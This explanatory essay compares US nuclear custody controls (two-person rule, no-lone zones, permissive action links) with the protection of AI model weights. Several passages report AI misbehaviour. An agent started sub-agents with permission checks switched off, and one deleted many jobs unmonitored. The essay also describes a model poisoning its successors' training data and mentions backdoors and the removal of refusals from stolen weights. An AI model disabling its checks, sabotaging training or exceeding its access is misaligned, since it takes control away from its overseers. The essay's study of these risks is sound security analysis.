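# Two-person integrity and nuclear custody controls as templates for access to AI model weights

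## What is being guarded, and what custody means

Custody is assigned, recorded responsibility for holding an object and controlling who can reach it. The United States built its custody of nuclear weapons around the rule that no one may be alone with a weapon, and the keepers of its cryptographic keys follow a similar one. AI developers now apply versions of this rule to model weights, the files that hold everything a model learned in training. The practical questions are who could single-handedly copy the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) and what a thief would then have.

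### Weights, and what a thief gains

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data. The architecture, which is separate from the weights, specifies which numbers combine with which.

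The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on security and AI about the theft of weights, and concluded that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model costs little compared with training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The models and prices are out of date, but the gap between training and running costs is still the reason to steal the weights.

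Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the model (its architecture and weights) from the surrounding system. Many safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, logs and the power to close an account, belong to the system, so a thief leaves them behind on the developer's servers. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them by further training or editing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that once people have a model's weights, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

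Two of Anthropic's products show how much can depend on the system around a model's weights. Fable 5 is generally available and Mythos 5 is invitation-only, but they have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a 186-page company document on the security blog rud.is. The difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not recover the copy.

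Model weights are large files. One trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 described the company's own weights as "multi-terabyte". Their size slows a thief who has to send them over a network. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The outbound bandwidth limit relies on this delay by capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Anthropic announced a preliminary version in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The cap does not stop someone who can plug a drive into the right machine, since a portable drive of several terabytes fits in a pocket. Still, weights are easier to guard than the architecture, which, as RAND pointed out, an engineer can memorize.

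### Where copies arise

Routine work on a model produces many files of weights. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and because some of them will fail, engineers save a checkpoint at intervals so that they can resume. A late checkpoint is a working model, only slightly less trained than the final one. To serve users, the company loads the final weights onto clusters of chips, and every cluster needs at least one full copy. The weights are unencrypted while a chip computes with them. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose, produces a new set of weights nearly as valuable as the old. Evaluation adds more running copies, sometimes of variants that no customer sees. For example, Anthropic's February report covers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Outside evaluators can often work through an interface, without holding the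 file.

Cloud partnerships place copies of the weights in other companies' data centers. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as well as its own service. It also had models for national security customers in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where it did not monitor usage, and a range of internal models that never left the company. By August, rud.is reports, Anthropic expected weights to become harder to protect, partly because of new computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. A thief can choose the worst-guarded copy, and RAND had included "additional (less secure) copies" in its list of 38 ways to get at weights.

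The number of people who could copy a model's weights is separate from the number who work with the model. RAND noted that most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can give its staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. The number who could still take a copy should be small, but outsiders can only guess at it, and the guesses in one public argument differ widely.

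In its security policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked whether this included staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers house the machines. If so, he guessed, the exception covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had consulted had assumed 50 to 100. He objected that a promise to protect against corporate espionage should cover the three companies best placed to carry it out. He still thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

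Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic answered that "insider" commonly covers anyone with authorized access, and that he did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights. Habryka replied that authorization did not matter, because a data center executive can more or less walk up to the machine. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. He still guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machine would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

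Neither man offered a count, so the figures are worth little as estimates. The argument is more useful for showing that "access" can mean permission to read the file, a login on a machine that holds it, or the ability to physically handle that machine. A custody rule that governs only permissions does not restrict the access that the technician and the data center manager already have.

### Four aims of custody

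People may have any of four aims when they talk about securing weights, and a control that serves one aim can be useless for another.

Preventing theft means that no one leaves with a copy of the weights, while preventing unauthorized use means that no one runs the model without permission, even if the file never moves. Anthropic had a case of unauthorized use without theft in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, with no filter on biological questions. Anthropic closed the route the same day it was alerted by an outside tip. Because nobody took any weights, even a perfect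 defence against theft would not have prevented the incident.

Preventing tampering means ensuring that no one secretly changes the weights, or the data and code that produce them. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. RAND's study covered only theft and copying, not tampering. Tampering calls for different defences because the attacker brings a small change in and carries nothing out, so a limit on outbound traffic will not catch it. The attacker could also be a model. One of the paths to sabotage that Anthropic assessed in February was a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

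The remaining aim is to know where everything is. For weights, this means keeping a current list of every copy, its location and the person responsible for it. The list does not stop anyone by itself, but without it a company cannot tell whether it has deleted every copy of an old checkpoint, or which copy is on a machine that an intruder has just broken into.

The controls that come from nuclear custody, and from the handling of cryptographic keys beside it, each lean toward one of these aims:

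- The two-person concept, which requires at least two qualified people wherever anyone can reach a weapon, mainly prevents tampering.
- No-lone zones, areas that no one may occupy alone, apply the same protection against tampering to a whole room.
- Permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, prevent unauthorized use.
- Guards, fences and vaults prevent theft.
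- Serial-number checks and signed handovers tell the custodians where each weapon is.
- The material balance, a comparison of a facility's records with what measurement finds there, does the same for plutonium and uranium.
- Two-person integrity, the rule that no single person may have access to certain cryptographic keys, mainly prevents theft in the form of secret copying.

These assignments are approximate because the controls overlap. Having two people watch a warhead also makes it harder to steal, and a thief who takes a locked weapon still has to defeat the lock to use it.

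### Insiders and stolen accounts

An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access that they could misuse. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that such a person does "wittingly or unwittingly" by using authorized access. An outsider who has stolen an employee's password can look identical to an insider in a log file, but the two call for different defences. Recent cases at AI companies include both.

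Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. In January a jury had convicted a former Google employee whom the authorities accused of stealing thousands of pages on the company's AI technology for China. In July three outside researchers, from the security firm Hacktron AI, had gotten into OpenAI's main code repository. They started by breaking into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and had help from one of Anthropic's models.

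None of these is a known theft of weights, and OpenAI told Reuters that it does not keep weights in that repository. In autumn 2026, Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are known. In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. The short list offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts also generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

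Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls on weights, several of which are clearly meant to stop someone using a stolen account. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Staff prove their identity with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot capture, and only company-approved devices can connect to systems containing weights. The most sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. These controls hinder an outsider with a copied password, but an employee using an approved laptop in the office already meets every condition. Background checks and the presence of a colleague help guard against employees but do nothing about a remote intruder. Two-party control, which Anthropic also uses, requires a second person to approve a request for access. It can hinder both employees and intruders,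 provided that the intruder has not stolen two accounts and the approver reads what they approve.

AI agents blur the distinction. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered the agents, so staff learned what had happened from the deletions. No one had stolen an account, and the employee apparently intended no harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that models working inside government agencies can pose the same risks as human staff, and that insider-risk programs have not yet adapted.

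Two-person rules guard chiefly against trusted employees with real access, whom Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop. Its February report excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its scope because defending against them would take more security than the company has achieved. The August report keeps the exclusion and adds that no frontier developer has reached that level of security.

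### Why people reach for the nuclear comparison

Nuclear custody controls are an appealing template partly because officials now describe the stakes of protecting model weights as very high. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies in autumn 2026 to ask about attempts to steal their weights. In the letters, which Alper saw, he warned that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a wider shift of decisions about who may use frontier models from open politics to national security. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said that it was "further controlling access to model weights". Nuclear custodians have decades of practice at keeping a trusted person from acting alone, and AI companies may be able to learn from them.

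High stakes alone do not show that nuclear custody methods would work for model weights. A warhead is in one place at a time and is missing if stolen, whereas a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. A warhead can also sit locked away for years, while RAND assumed that commercial models must be available online more or less constantly. A fair test therefore means taking each control separately, identifying the physical facts that make it work, and checking whether they hold for a file that many machines use at once. The test must rely on the control's actual record, including its failures, rather than its reputation. Where copying is the issue, evidence from cryptographic keys should count for more than evidence from warheads, because a spy can copy a key and leave it in its safe.

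The test should also consider how much a control slows work, and give little credit to one that people follow only when they aren't in a hurry. NDTV quotes Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A nuclear storage site can tolerate a rule that slows every visit, but researchers who start dozens of jobs a day on the same weights may look for a way around it.

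## The two-person concept and no-lone zones for US nuclear weapons

The Air Force applies the two-person concept in its no-lone zones, and the Department of Energy, whose plants assemble and dismantle the warheads, has its own version. Both publish their rules, which focus much more on what the second person must know and do than on how many people are present.

### The rules now in force

The historian Alex Wellerstein's primer, *Two-man rule* (2018), takes its statement of the rule's purpose from the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The Air Force replaced that instruction in March 2020 with a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in April 2022. The amended text still appears to be in force. Its supplement for Europe and Africa, also titled *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), was last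 changed in March 2024. The directive above the 2020 instruction, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), replaced only its own predecessor.

The stated purpose became more modest between the two instructions. In 2013 the aim was that someone alone "cannot" do anything wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. Since 2020 it has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, because a colleague standing nearby can notice a wrong act and step in but cannot make it impossible.

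"Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together. The Department of Defense sets four surety standards, and it reissued them in December 2024 in the *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). They call for measures to prevent:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, or from one that an aircraft has jettisoned;
- deliberate arming, launching or releasing without proper orders;
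- inadvertent arming, launching or releasing;
- unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

The two-person concept serves mainly to stop deliberate acts and mistakes by people with access. Only the last of the Department of Defense's surety standards changed much in 2024. The earlier version, in the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), called only for "adequate security". In the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

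The new wording does not bind crews until the services revise their own rules, and the Air Force's instruction still has the old wording. Two people in a vault can watch each other, but they cannot see someone changing the weapon's software from another building. The Pentagon has separate cybersecurity rules for that. An AI company that copied only the no-lone zone would not be guarding against remote access, and most ways to reach model weights are through a network.

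### Who counts as a second person

Under the Air Force rule, a commander authorizes each member of a two-person team and a supervisor verifies that the member qualifies. Each member must hold a reliability certification, know the surety requirements of the task, have completed surety training, have a designated part in the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) sets similar requirements, but it requires technical knowledge of the task and adds that each person must be in a position to take action.

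These criteria rule out most of the people who might be in the room. Suppose a technician attaches a cable to the wrong connector. A guard who has every clearance but does not know the procedure would not recognize the mistake, so even a trustworthy guard cannot serve as the second person for this task. Someone who approves a software request without understanding it is in much the same position.

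The Air Force teaches and tests this knowledge in an instructor-led course that people take before they start nuclear work and again every 15 months. Each course ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, and anyone who scores below 80 percent must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear duties. An unqualified person may enter a no-lone zone for a specific job, but only if a trained two-person team escorts them.

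The rules exclude some otherwise qualified people from two-person teams. Two people who hold only interim reliability certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling entry to a zone cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from any team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information on how someone might detonate a weapon without authorization. The ban denies people who know how to defeat a weapon's protections the opportunity to try.

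The reliability certification comes from the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. According to the Department of Defense manual, it applies to people who control, handle or have access to nuclear weapons and components, or who control other people's access to them. The Energy Department's counterpart, the Human Reliability Program, covers physical and mental suitability as well as reliability. The 2024 instruction requires continuous evaluation because a check at hiring cannot catch a debt, an illness or a grievance that comes later. The program makes it less likely that either member of a pair will misuse their access, and the two-person rule guards against anyone the program misses.

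### How closely the pair must watch

The Energy Department's manual describes two levels of coverage. Ordinary work requires zone coverage, in which a qualified team is in the area and able to detect a wrong act. The stricter level, person-to-person coverage, applies to weapons in a vulnerable state, such as those with exposed conventional explosive, reachable detonator cables or test equipment wired into their circuits. The manual dates from 2009, with a minor change in 2013, and the department's newer surety order does not list it among the directives that implement the program, so some details may have changed.

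Under person-to-person coverage, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. During work, both members of the team stay inside that distance, watch every operation and share responsibility for it. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, the workers perform it, and someone records that it is done, always in that order. One of the two may read only if both can step back from the weapon during the reading; otherwise, a third person must read. When work pauses and no one else is close, the pair may move away if they can see anyone who approaches.

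The manual ties the stricter coverage to the physical state of the weapon. When a weapon is assembled with conventional explosive, this coverage begins once workers open the explosive's container. It ends once the weapon needs a particular signal or environment to detonate. A cover that keeps a lone person from reaching the dangerous parts also reduces the requirement to zone coverage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) sets a general order of preference that starts with eliminating a hazard, followed by engineered protection and then administrative measures, which would include two people watching each other.

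The Energy Department requires a team in the area unless a dual-lock system or another approved security system protects the weapon. The Air Force has a similar rule for storing critical components, such as certain missile guidance sets. If the components are in a vault without a team, every entrance must have either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or one lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a remote post staffed around the clock.

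During some maintenance at missile launch control sites, the Air Force lets one qualified person monitor a door alone, but only after crews have removed all critical components and secured the entrance with two combination locks. Nobody may know both combinations. If the door monitor knows one of them, the maintenance team must also fit a numbered seal and confirm its serial number with someone off the site, both when they close the seal and when they break it. They may not keep unused seals on the site, presumably so that no one can replace a broken one. The old Titan II silos used distance to prevent one person from launching a missile alone. According to Wellerstein's primer, a launch required two keys to be turned at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

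### Violations and exceptions

Air Force personnel must report a violation of the two-person concept whenever a lone individual in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if no damage occurred. Losing sight of someone is not in itself a violation. For example, one member of a larger group may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is. A teammate may also go briefly out of sight when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

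The Air Force allows deviations from the two-person concept when a weapon system's own safety rules permit them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. A war exercise does not count as an emergency, and crews must report any deviation they make in a real one. AI companies would need an equally narrow definition of an emergency, since an outage that cuts off paying customers can feel like one to the engineers fixing it.

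The response to a lapse depends on what the lone person could have done. If someone has stored a critical component improperly and investigators cannot rule out tampering, the Air Force withdraws the component's certification. This works because the Air Force still has the component and can test, repair or scrap it. The exposure of a secret code is harder to remedy. The Air Force does not accept tamper-detecting seals as a substitute for two-person control where an operational code that cannot be overwritten passes through a device. A broken seal would reveal the intrusion, but the custodians could not then change the code that the intruder might have read. Model weights have the same weakness, because a developer who later discovers that someone has copied them cannot disable the copy.

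### What the second person is worth

Suppose one person in 1,000 would abuse access to a nuclear weapon. If access requires two people, and an honest partner always stops a wrong act, the pair fails only when both are corrupt. If one person's corruption is independent of the other's, the chance of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Honest people also miss things. If the second person misses or approves one in ten wrong acts, the chance becomes 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. That risk is a hundred times higher than with the ideal pair and only ten times lower than with one person alone. This estimate also assumes that one person always does the work and the other always watches. If either could abuse access, the risk roughly doubles, to one in 5,000.

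A third person who also misses one act in ten would bring the original figure down to one in 100,000, but only if the two watchers miss things independently. If half of each watcher's misses come from a shared cause, such as an alarm that draws both of them to the window, both will miss about 5.3 percent of wrong acts rather than 1 percent. Adding more watchers affected by the same cause would never bring the share they all miss below 5 percent.

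| Who is watching | Chance that a wrong act succeeds |
|---|---|
| No one | 1 in 1,000 |
| One watcher, who fails only if also corrupt | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One watcher, who misses one act in ten | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two such watchers, missing independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two such watchers, with half of each one's misses from a shared cause | about 1 in 19,000 |

These numbers are illustrative. The Energy Department's 2026 order limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Those limits apply to hardware, and the order gives no comparable figure for a pair of people. The department also wants two independent measures against unintended detonation, each able to interrupt every credible chain of events. It counts measures that work only in combination as one. By that standard, two workers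 who each assume that the other is checking are at best a single safeguard.

Two people's failures can be correlated for many reasons. They may be tired on the same night shift or under pressure from the same commander. A junior airman may doubt himself before he doubts a sergeant, and friends who have worked together for years may stop checking each other. Neither agency's criteria for a team mention rank or friendship. The Air Force also uses a standardized lesson plan and draws its tests from one bank of questions. This helps ensure that both people recognize the usual wrong acts, but both may miss an unusual one.

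Someone who means harm can also choose when to act. A miss rate of one in ten might mean that every partner misses a tenth of wrong acts, or that nine partners in ten catch them all and the tenth catches none. In the second case, an insider can wait for a shift with the inattentive partner, and the risk goes back to one in 1,000. The worst pairing on the roster therefore matters more than the average. Collusion is worse still, because a corrupt employee who recruits a friend is not working with a randomly assigned partner.

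Several of the Air Force's minor rules can be understood as ways to keep failures independent. The people who store and account for seals are not allowed to install them. Someone off the site, who does not share the team's fatigue or friendships, confirms each seal's number. The ban on pairing two people with interim certification avoids relying on two incomplete background checks at once.

It is hard to learn from public sources how often pairs fail. The Air Force requires internal reports of violations, but these cover only lapses that somebody noticed and admitted. Wellerstein planned to list known violations in his primer but had not done so when he last updated the page in June 2018. Little can be inferred from the lack of a public list about how well the rule works. The case for the two-person concept rests mostly on its design, and an AI company that adopts it will have to find out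 for itself how often its second person fails.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more security forces may produce less security. He identified three ways this could happen: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

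A common-mode error is a failure that defeats several safeguards at once, and adding a safeguard can introduce one. If any guard can open a vault alone, each new guard helps protect it from outside attackers but also makes it more vulnerable to theft by staff. If one guard in 1,000 is corrupt, a force of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one corrupt guard, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance.

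The two-person concept avoids much of this problem because a corrupt member still needs the partner to fail. Some risk remains because pairs and escorts require more people with access than solitary work does, and any of them might be alone with a weapon during an emergency deviation. The same trade-off applies to weights. Requiring more people to agree before anyone can copy them reduces the risk from insiders, but increasing the number who can each approve a copy alone may raise it.

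Social shirking is taking less care because you think someone else is taking it. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a commentary on Sagan's article, gives the example of the accidental shooting-down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Two fighter pilots were each responsible for identifying the aircraft. The second could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Without a second, independent identification, the first pilot's mistake went uncorrected. This is probably the most serious of Sagan's objections for the two-person concept, because the concept's value depends on the watcher's effort. The Energy Department's requirement to read, perform and record each step offers some protection, since a partner who has to read a step aloud must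 take an active part.

Overcompensation happens when people take larger risks because they feel safer. A manager who trusts two-person teams might leave weapons exposed for longer, and a company that trusts its approval system might allow more copies of its weights.

Sagan claims that extra guards can backfire, not that they usually do. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simplified security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the reasoning is coherent, but because the model was built from the hypotheses, it cannot show how often real guard forces behave this way. Carroll largely accepted the warning and attributed the difficulty to the difference between how designers expect redundancy to work and how people operate it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards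 Will Do the Job*, also replied to Sagan, focusing on the number of guards. The argument against more guards has a limit, since a force too small to stop an armed attack fails however honest its members are. For the two-person concept, a third or fourth watcher is worth adding only if that person is likely to catch something the others would miss.

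## Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons

The two-person concept relies on at least one honest, qualified person beside the weapon. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon itself, offers some protection even without such a person, for example after an ally takes the weapon without permission or an enemy captures it.

### Thin custody in Europe

During the 1950s the United States feared that Soviet tanks would overrun Western Europe, but keeping an army there large enough to stop them was politically impossible. It equipped its NATO allies with nuclear weapons instead, as *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Steven Bellovin, 2004) recounts. The weapons legally stayed in American custody, which the Defense Department took to mean that nobody could gain access to one without authorization except by force.

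American custodians could meet that definition fairly well with weapons that were slow to prepare. For a short-range rocket such as the Honest John, they held the arming plug, which the warhead needed to detonate, and inserted it only after authenticating an order. Aircraft on alert left much less time. In one story, whose details are hazy, visitors on an inspection found a German or Turkish plane on a runway with American nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

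Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy doubted that such arrangements were legal. At a hearing in February 1960, its acting chairman, Chet Holifield, accepted that a guard beside a loaded allied interceptor was much like a guard outside a bunker, but said the United States no longer had possession once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson argued that loading the weapon onto an allied aircraft already amounted to joint custody. A subcommittee toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries and reported to the new Kennedy administration in early 1961. It called for new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse.

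Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, normally four in each squadron. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every weapon dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American forces. Wiesner's latest estimated completion date was August 1964.

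Wiesner also set out four things that a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought that existing precautions already partly met the first aim, and that the available hardware would make protection against a lone individual "probably decisive". The hardware would also deter unauthorized use by the troops holding the weapons. The last aim could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The first PALs were therefore much better at restraining a weapon's lawful holders than at defeating a well-equipped thief.

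### How a PAL probably works

PAL designs are secret. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, pieced together his account from declassified papers, published books and technical reports on weapon safety. He admitted at the end that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work, so his account is best read as a mix of documented features and educated guesses.

The early hardware is the best documented. Under the plan Wiesner described to Kennedy, most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to convert would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs and for short-range weapons would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner proposed no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a missile so small that a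 lock was difficult to fit.

A declassified memo from January 1961 describes how a prototype permissive action link would work. A decoder sits deep inside the weapon, and a cable connects it to a socket that the crew can reach. A switch in the decoder interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until the right signal comes through the cable. An intruder could easily reach the socket, but breaking it open wouldn't bypass the switch. To do that, the intruder would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together.

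Bellovin reports that later PALs use codes of six or twelve digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Separate codes can arm different groups of weapons, test the lock or change its key. Early PALs could be bypassed with difficulty. Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type, CAT F, but evidence of a successful bypass would presumably be secret.

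Such short codes are workable because the number of attempts is limited. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and someone who could try one every second would find it in about six days on average. If the weapon allowed only five tries (an assumed figure, since Bellovin gives none), the chance of guessing right would be 1 in 200,000 for a six-digit code and 1 in 200 billion for a twelve-digit code.

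Simple combination locks were weaker, and in 1981 they still made up half of all PALs. Some had four digits so that two people could each know half of the combination. Either person would then have only 100 possibilities left to try. At ten seconds each, they could try them all in less than 17 minutes if the lock didn't limit attempts and nobody was watching.

Bellovin's best guess is that the switch in a modern weapon blocks the high voltage that the detonators need, because the weapon's safety devices work by keeping electricity away from the detonators and several sources hint that PALs do the same. He suspects that early versions used rotors like those in the cipher machines of the Second World War, and that newer ones use a microprocessor. He supposes that a tamper-resistant skin around the parts prevents anyone from bypassing the lock. He found no published evidence that the lock encrypts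 the timing of the explosion, and several technical reasons to doubt that it does.

Bellovin distinguishes the PAL from a separate safety device that also requires a particular signal. The safety device guards against accidents by requiring a 24-bit pattern that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern is unclassified because secrecy would not help prevent accidents. A PAL has to stop an enemy who could look up a published code, so its code must be secret. The code must also be stored outside the weapon, so that someone who captures and studies the weapon cannot learn how to arm it.

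### Possession without use

Guards and vaults protect a weapon by keeping people away from it. If someone steals it anyway, a PAL requires the thief to obtain a code, kept somewhere else, before using it. The theft is still serious because the thief has the plutonium, which a state with its own weapons program might recover and rework. But the owner has more time to find the weapon.

This separation protects the weapon only as well as the code is guarded. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would make the weapon as ready as an unlocked one, but also as vulnerable, since anyone who overpowered the custodian might get both the weapon and its code. Custody is still necessary with a PAL, but much of the burden moves from guarding a large weapon that has to be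 near the front to guarding a short code that can be kept far behind it.

For model weights the nearest counterpart is encryption, with the decryption key in place of the code.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. Most measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet. A permissive action link, for example, stops an unauthorized crew but also stops an authorized crew that has not received the code.

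American officers strongly opposed the locks. Bellovin says this was because they resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. Wiesner had assured the White House that the devices were too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the number to unlock it failed to arrive, but called this a problem of communication and management.

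Getting the codes to commanders was the step most likely to fail in a war. Declassified studies obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Blair (2014) describes these findings and notes that successive presidents granted launch authority in advance, under certain conditions. That authority was of little use to a commander without the codes, and the attack that made delegation necessary could also destroy the headquarters that held the codes.

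A missing code is also worse than an ordinary fault because it can disable every weapon at once. Suppose each of 1,000 missiles has an independent 1 percent chance of a mechanical failure. About ten will fail and the rest will fly. If instead they all need a code that has a 1 percent chance of never arriving, the average loss is still ten missiles, but either all of them fly or none do. Planners who mainly want to guarantee retaliation will find the second risk much harder to accept. Sagan warned that extra guards could cause this kind of common-mode error, and a lock can cause it too.

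According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them move short-range nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. A control meant to reduce danger thus made it acceptable to put more weapons within the enemy's reach. Sagan calls this overcompensation, although the tradeoff may have been reasonable if the locks were as good as the generals believed.

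Installation also took longer than Kennedy's memorandum suggested. Bellovin notes that in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey, two allies hostile to each other, still had no PALs. That year, the army and air force of one of these countries apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order for NATO weapons did not cover Minuteman missiles because they were in silos in the United States. In August 1963, officials postponed a decision on locks for the missiles until a feasibility report was ready, according to a catalogue summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

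Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later researched nuclear command, claimed that the locks did arrive but the Air Force defeated them. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command set every lock to 00000000 because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. His checklist required crews to confirm that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the locks as defense secretary, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

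The Air Force denied the story in a written answer to the House Armed Services Committee, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual shows a panel with eight thumbwheels, normally set to zeros. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual gives a different normal setting and adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. The manual changed because engineers had removed the enabling code from the launch center and fitted a panel that needed a code sent with the launch order, as the command's official history for 1977 records.

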